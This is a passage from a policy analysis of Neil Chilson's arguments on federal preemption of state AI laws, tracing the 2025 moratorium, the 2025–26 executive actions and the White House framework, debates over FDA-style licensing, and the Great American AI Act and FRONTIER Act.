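Suppose parents sue a chatbot maker for negligence after its product encourages their child to self-harm. On Chilson's reading, the moratorium would not block the suit, because negligence law covers all kinds of products. On the literal reading it would, because negligence law was not written to promote AI. A court would probably have let the suit proceed, but the company would have had a serious new argument for dismissal.

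In 2025, Maine required businesses to tell consumers when they are talking to an AI. The moratorium would have blocked this rule because it singles out AI. Chilson proposed requiring all similar systems to disclose what they are, which might have worked. But a state would then have had to regulate scripted phone menus to regulate chatbots, which is an odd result for a policy meant to reduce regulation.

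Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians' voices, is the hardest case. In *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, Bullock (2025) writes for the Institute for Law and AI that the act prohibits reproducing an artist's voice by any technological means, but that legislators clearly passed it because of AI. He found no agreement among experts on whether such a law is "generally applicable," and no past cases that help much in answering the question. Whatever the answer, the House text would have exempted any part of the act that carried a criminal penalty.

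The moratorium would almost certainly have blocked a state law requiring employers to audit hiring software for bias. Employers would still have had to obey discrimination law, but rejected applicants would have had less evidence in court. The state could hardly have used Chilson's solution, because it would have had to make employers audit their human interviewers too. This case best supports the coalition's argument that general laws sometimes need AI-specific ones to work.

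The exception for criminal penalties, which the House added after Chilson's thread, would also have let Tennessee enforce its felony law on training chatbots, while the moratorium would have blocked Maine's mild disclosure rule. States that wanted to regulate AI would have had a reason to make violations a crime.

### The "undue or disproportionate burden" test

On June 26, 2025, Senator Cruz told a reporter that the Senate text "does not impact in any way the Elvis Act," according to Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025). Within days he agreed to the five-year compromise, which named laws on voice and likeness but made them subject to the burden test.

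Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, explained why the Institute for Law and AI doubted that the moratorium's new text would protect the ELVIS Act. They thought the comma before the burden test showed that the test applied to every law on the list. The act's costs fall almost entirely on AI companies, so a court could easily find its burden disproportionate. They also warned that some laws the new text did not name, such as those on facial recognition, might become more vulnerable.

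Reason reported that Chilson thought the new wording improved the chances of laws like the ELVIS Act. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* instead defended the text as naming some laws that were already exempt. But if those laws were already exempt, adding a burden test could only weaken their protection. Chilson's argument is better because the earlier text left the ELVIS Act's status unclear.

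Arnold and Bullock's reading is plausible but probably too pessimistic about the ELVIS Act. The moratorium's text allowed burdens needed to "reasonably effectuate" a law's broader purpose, and Tennessee can hardly protect singers from voice cloning without burdening the companies that offer it. A judge might also doubt that Congress, having named laws on voice and likeness, meant to exclude the best-known example.

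The burden test was a bigger threat to ordinary lawsuits. Senator Cantwell argued in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* that it would affect thousands of pending cases against social media companies, because parents and school districts would have to prove that the law they relied on was not too burdensome. The parents in the negligence case above would have had to prove the same thing. The Maine disclosure rule and the audit duty would still have failed because both single out AI, though a disclosure rule for children might have qualified as an online safety law.

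### A ban before a federal standard

Even people who favored uniform rules could object that Congress was blocking state laws without replacing them. The IAPP reported that Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, distinguished harmonizing the rules from simply banning them and said people could see the ban as a ten-year "free pass." Brookman told Hendrix that preempting state protections was a bad idea, and "even worse" without offering federal ones. After the Senate vote, Sen. Marsha Blackburn wrote in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* that states were "standing in the gap" while Congress worked on the issues.

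Chilson expected tort law, consumer protection and civil rights law to continue to apply, so he did not accept that a moratorium would leave a gap. On this view, a moratorium only removes an extra layer of rules, and Congress can add federal ones when it finds a real need. This is a reasonable answer for harms that existing law clearly covers, such as an employer using software to discriminate deliberately. It is much weaker for the disclosure rule and the audit duty, where the state wants information that general law may not require.

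The objection grew stronger in the year after the vote. By June 2026, according to Engine, Congress had passed a law requiring platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes, but no broader AI framework. Over the same session, states enacted at least a dozen chatbot bills. Washington, for example, required companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human and to respond when users express thoughts of self-harm. The House moratorium would have blocked rules like these when no federal equivalent existed.

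A ten-year ban on state AI laws might even have made federal rules less likely. AI companies would already have had most of what they wanted from Congress, so they would have had little reason to accept federal rules in exchange for preemption.

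## The federal rules Chilson has proposed and supported

In March 2025, two months before the moratorium appeared, Chilson and Smith gave the Trump administration a list of ways to restrain state AI laws. The president could act on some of them alone, while others needed Congress.

### The March 2025 proposals

Chilson and Smith wanted the president to have agencies publish guidance on when a state's AI rules would make it ineligible for federal money. They named BEAD, which funds broadband, and the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing. A legislature considering an AI bill would then have to weigh it against losing the state's broadband grant. The Senate's version of the moratorium later put a similar condition on federal money, with a firmer legal basis, because Congress may attach conditions to the money it spends. An agency generally can't add a condition that Congress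 didn't authorize, so a state that lost its grant under guidance alone would have had good grounds to sue. The CHIPS Act is also an odd choice, since most of its grants go to chip companies rather than states.

Three of the proposals needed legislation. One, a "negative liability" law, would limit the liability of developers of general-purpose models for damage that other people do with them. If a criminal used a language model to write emails that appeared to come from a bank, the victims could sue the criminal but might have no claim against the model's developer. Chilson and Smith explained elsewhere in their comment why they wanted to protect developers, but they described the law in one sentence and left hard cases unresolved. For example, they did not specify whether it would protect a developer that knew criminals were using its model and did nothing.

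The safe harbor would exempt developers that adopted a set of "light-touch" practices from other state and federal regulatory requirements. If those practices were testing models for dangerous abilities and publishing the results, for example, New York couldn't impose its own safety rules on a developer that did both. The proposal's merits depend almost entirely on which practices would qualify, and Chilson and Smith didn't list any.

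Under a right to compute, government at any level could limit people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes only where this was "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The wording closely resembles that of strict scrutiny, the toughest test US courts apply, which they mostly reserve for laws that restrict fundamental rights or classify people by race. Few ordinary business regulations would survive it. A state that wanted employers to audit their hiring software, for example, might have to prove that no less restrictive rule would work.

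In their last proposal, Chilson and Smith wanted the attorney general to prepare a brief supporting a private lawsuit based on the dormant Commerce Clause, and the administration to announce that it would back such cases. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and judges have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against that commerce or unduly burden it, even where Congress has not acted.

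The announcement alone might have discouraged some legislators, but the doctrine is a weak basis for Chilson's argument about spillover. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though most of the farmers who had to comply were in other states. A California AI rule that changes products in Ohio looks fairly similar to that ban.

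### The December 2025 order and the January 2026 letter

In November 2025 President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, Jung reports, and in December he signed an executive order that used some of the tools Chilson and Smith had suggested. The order threatened states with the loss of federal money, including some BEAD funds. It also created the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws directly, whereas Chilson and Smith had asked the department only to support private cases. The department did join a private company's lawsuit in Colorado.

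The order also directed White House advisers to recommend to Congress a preemption law that would spare state AI laws protecting children. Chilson and Smith had proposed no such exception. The order did not include their liability limit, safe harbor or right to compute.

The overlap is not evidence that Chilson influenced the order. Senator Cruz had made BEAD money conditional on state AI policy six months earlier, and many groups were asking for a single national standard.

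An executive order can't override state laws by itself, so supporters of preemption still needed Congress. On January 28, 2026, Chilson and Thierer signed a letter to members of Congress, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), with representatives of more than 40 other organizations, including technology trade groups such as NetChoice. The signatories asked Congress to "temporarily" preempt "certain" state laws specific to AI while it developed a lasting national framework, but they did not specify which laws or for how long.

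The letter was more modest in tone than the ten-year moratorium, but it also put preemption before federal rules, an order the moratorium's critics had already attacked. The signatories wrote that existing laws and federal agencies would remain in place in the meantime.

### The White House's four-page framework

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, the recommendations that the December order had called for. Critics dismissed the four-page document as empty. Chilson (2026), in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, answered that it was a "term sheet," the outline of demands that parties to a complicated deal exchange before they draft a contract. He wrote that each of its seven sections gives Congress the president's position on bills already under negotiation, on subjects such as child safety and intellectual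 property.

This fairly describes the document's purpose. In *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, Kraus (2026) also expected the document to guide negotiations rather than become law as written.

On preemption, the White House asked Congress to stop states from doing three things:

- regulating AI development
- penalizing developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models"
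- unduly burdening the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it.

Kraus compares the last of these to the right-to-compute bills that several states have considered and Montana has enacted. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their zoning powers over data centers and other AI infrastructure, and control over their own use of AI. Chilson called this "far more federalism-friendly than the Constitution requires." That is true, but the Constitution requires little here, because Congress has very broad power to preempt state regulation of a national industry.

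Some critics called the framework immunity for AI companies and compared it to Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Chilson thought they had it backward, because Section 230 limited companies' liability under existing kinds of lawsuit, while the framework would stop states from creating new duties and new grounds for suing developers over harm that others cause. People could still sue over negligence or defective products under ordinary tort law.

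Chilson is right that the framework promises to keep more liability than Section 230 did, but its clause on third parties could undercut that promise. State tort law has long held manufacturers accountable for defects that make foreseeable misuse more likely, according to Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*. If fraud victims sued a developer for negligently releasing a model without basic safeguards, their suit would rely on a generally applicable law, but it would also seek to hold the developer liable for someone else's crime. Congress would have to decide which clause takes precedence. Chilson's distinction also fits badly with his own March 2025 proposal, because a law limiting developers' liability for what third parties do would work much as he says Section 230 did.

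"Undue burden" is another problem because, as Just Security points out, the phrase has no established meaning in preemption law. It comes from the dormant Commerce Clause, where courts weigh a state law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits. The White House asked only about the burden on AI, not the benefits. Under the White House's test, a court could strike down a useful state law for slowing the adoption of AI, even if the law barely affected interstate commerce. The phrase "undue or disproportionate burden" had already caused trouble in the June 2025 compromise. Congress could avoid repeating this by listing the kinds of state law it wants to preempt.

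Just Security also challenges Chilson's reliance on general law. In lawsuits over suicides and violence, AI companies have argued that chatbots are services and so fall outside product liability law, and that they owe no duty of care to users who use chatbots for therapy. It is too early to know whether courts will accept these arguments, but if they do, the general laws that Chilson wants to preserve will cover less than he expects.

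Two of Chilson's arguments for the framework are in tension. He wrote that a patchwork would make it impossible for any company to build products that comply with fifty legal regimes at once, but also that the strictest state's rules could become the national standard. If companies can comply everywhere by following the strictest state's rules, compliance is not impossible. The second argument is better, and even some opponents accept its prediction. Knapp (2026), in *Congress needs an AI framework now*, writes that a few states are more likely to set a "de-facto national standard" than to create a patchwork. Knapp, who works for a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, finds this reassuring, while Chilson objects that most of the country never voted for those states' legislators.

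The framework is weakest on the risks of frontier models. Kraus notes that its only recommendation on cyber and biological threats asks Congress to ensure that the appropriate agencies can understand what these models can do. The framework proposes no safety testing before release, and it advises Congress against creating a new federal body to write AI rules. Chilson replied to critics that six of its seven sections offer something besides preemption. But few of those sections would put duties on AI companies. The main exception is child safety, where the White House wants age checks and features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. States would give up their frontier safety laws and get almost nothing on frontier safety in return.

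### Licensing and frontier safety

Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that officials who had dismissed frontier risks began to take them seriously after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cybersecurity abilities, in April 2026. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was considering a requirement that advanced models be "proven safe" before release, "just like an FDA drug."

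Chilson and Thierer, who had argued against an "FDA for Algorithms" in 2023, responded with *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. They mainly argue that incentives make Food and Drug Administration officials too cautious, because the public blames the agency when an approved drug hurts people but hardly ever blames it for deaths that an earlier approval would have prevented. Their example is propranolol, a beta blocker for heart conditions. The agency approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. They cite estimates that delays in approving beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year.

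They think delaying AI models could do even more harm, because a general-purpose model is useful in almost every part of the economy. They add that approval procedures favor large companies, which can pay for lawyers and wait for a decision, and that requiring approval for software that generates speech may violate the First Amendment. Instead of licensing, they want the government to support voluntary testing, technical standards, information-sharing and a rapid response to specific threats. They would also give cybersecurity defenders early access to powerful models.

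The point about incentives is good, and a regulator of AI models would probably face the same pressure. But they also compare the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months an AI model is typically in use, which is misleading because most of those years go to laboratory work and clinical trials. The FDA's review of a finished application usually takes about a year. That would still be far too slow for AI, but lawmakers could require tests before release without copying the FDA's timetable. The drug analogy also leaves out harm to bystanders. A bad drug mostly hurts the patients who take it, while a model that helped someone attack a power grid would hurt people who had never used it.

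The White House played down Hassett's remarks. Then, on June 12, the Commerce Department used its export powers to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a license. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers because it saw no other way to comply.

*What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, a response in Chilson's newsletter, describes the order as more arbitrary than drug regulation because officials had acted on unexplained concerns and without published standards. It also criticizes Anthropic for spreading panic about frontier models, but calls the government's action "nothing to celebrate." It ends by calling on Congress to pass "a balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety," with clear standards, transparent procedures and civilian control.

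This is a change of emphasis from March 2025, when Chilson and Smith wrote that models pose "no inherent consumer risks" until someone applies them to a purpose. A statute on frontier model safety regulates models, or at least the government's power over them, rather than particular uses. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a threat to national security is not a consumer risk in the usual sense and the 2025 safe harbor already involved federal standards for developers. The post also opposes government licensing before release, so the statute it proposes might restrain officials more than companies.

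The use-based approach is harder to defend once its advocates accept that frontier models need their own safety law. If the danger came only from people who misuse a model, Congress would only need to punish those people.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had published a proposal for such a law on June 4, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Its main provisions on frontier models, as Bullock describes them, would work as follows:

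- Frontier developers would have to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, release information about each model's abilities and safety tests, and report serious incidents.
- Independent auditors would regularly assess whether a developer's precautions were adequate.
- The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the auditors and write detailed rules for them. It would get $100 million a year and leave its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.
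- For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." Generally applicable laws and rules on "post-deployment activities" would survive.

Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law and AI, calls this the best federal framework for frontier safety so far. He argues that only the federal government has the expertise to supervise audits properly. In Illinois, for example, developers will choose and pay their own auditors under vague standards, which rewards auditors for being lenient. His argument supports Chilson's view that rules for models should be federal, although Bullock wants a much stronger regulator than Chilson has proposed.

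Bullock nevertheless concludes that the draft would do more harm than good as written, because its preemption is too broad. "Development" includes training and fine-tuning a model, and no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating." Courts would probably look at a state law's practical effect rather than its stated subject. The Supreme Court did this when it struck down a California restriction on sales of certain pork, which the state had adopted to get around a federal law that barred states from regulating slaughterhouses.

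On that reading, Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly preempt Colorado's new law on automated decisions and some of California's privacy rules, both of which reach well beyond catastrophic risks. It might also preempt laws on chatbots for children if companies could comply with them only by retraining their models. He worries most about the laws that states would otherwise pass over the next three years, as the risks become clearer. His prediction about Colorado seems too confident, since that law mainly concerns how companies use automated systems, but the uncertainty is a good reason to narrow the text. He says he would consider it "a very reasonable compromise" if federal rules on frontier safety replaced only the equivalent state rules.

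Many politicians also objected. On June 16, more than 200 state legislators, almost evenly divided between the parties, asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* reported that the Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue."

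On July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a revised version of the frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act. It comes much closer to the exchange Bullock wanted. It preempts state rules only on transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, the bill would displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers.

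The bill also addresses the kind of action the government took against Anthropic in June. The commerce secretary could restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order there, and the developer could then go to court. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), this would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on those grounds.

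Chilson does not appear to have taken a public position on either the draft or the FRONTIER Act. His June newsletter post, his latest known statement on frontier legislation, mentions neither. His earlier views suggest he might support some provisions and oppose others. The FRONTIER Act would give him a single national standard for frontier developers and a published procedure for emergencies. But in March 2025 he and Smith wanted the government's AI safety institute, the forerunner of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to become an ordinary part of its parent agency and stay out of controversial policy. The draft would have made the center a regulator. Mandatory audits also go well beyond the voluntary testing that he and Thierer recommended.

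Congress had not enacted a broad preemption law by early December 2026. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day of its introduction, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working that month on a separate draft that would override state AI laws, require AI companies to take reasonable care to prevent harm, and let the government block unsafe models. The draft might therefore come close to the licensing that Chilson opposes.

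Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will expire. Democrats will then control both chambers, as Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) note in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. Axios predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably work from the party's own AI framework rather than Trahan's deal with Obernolte.
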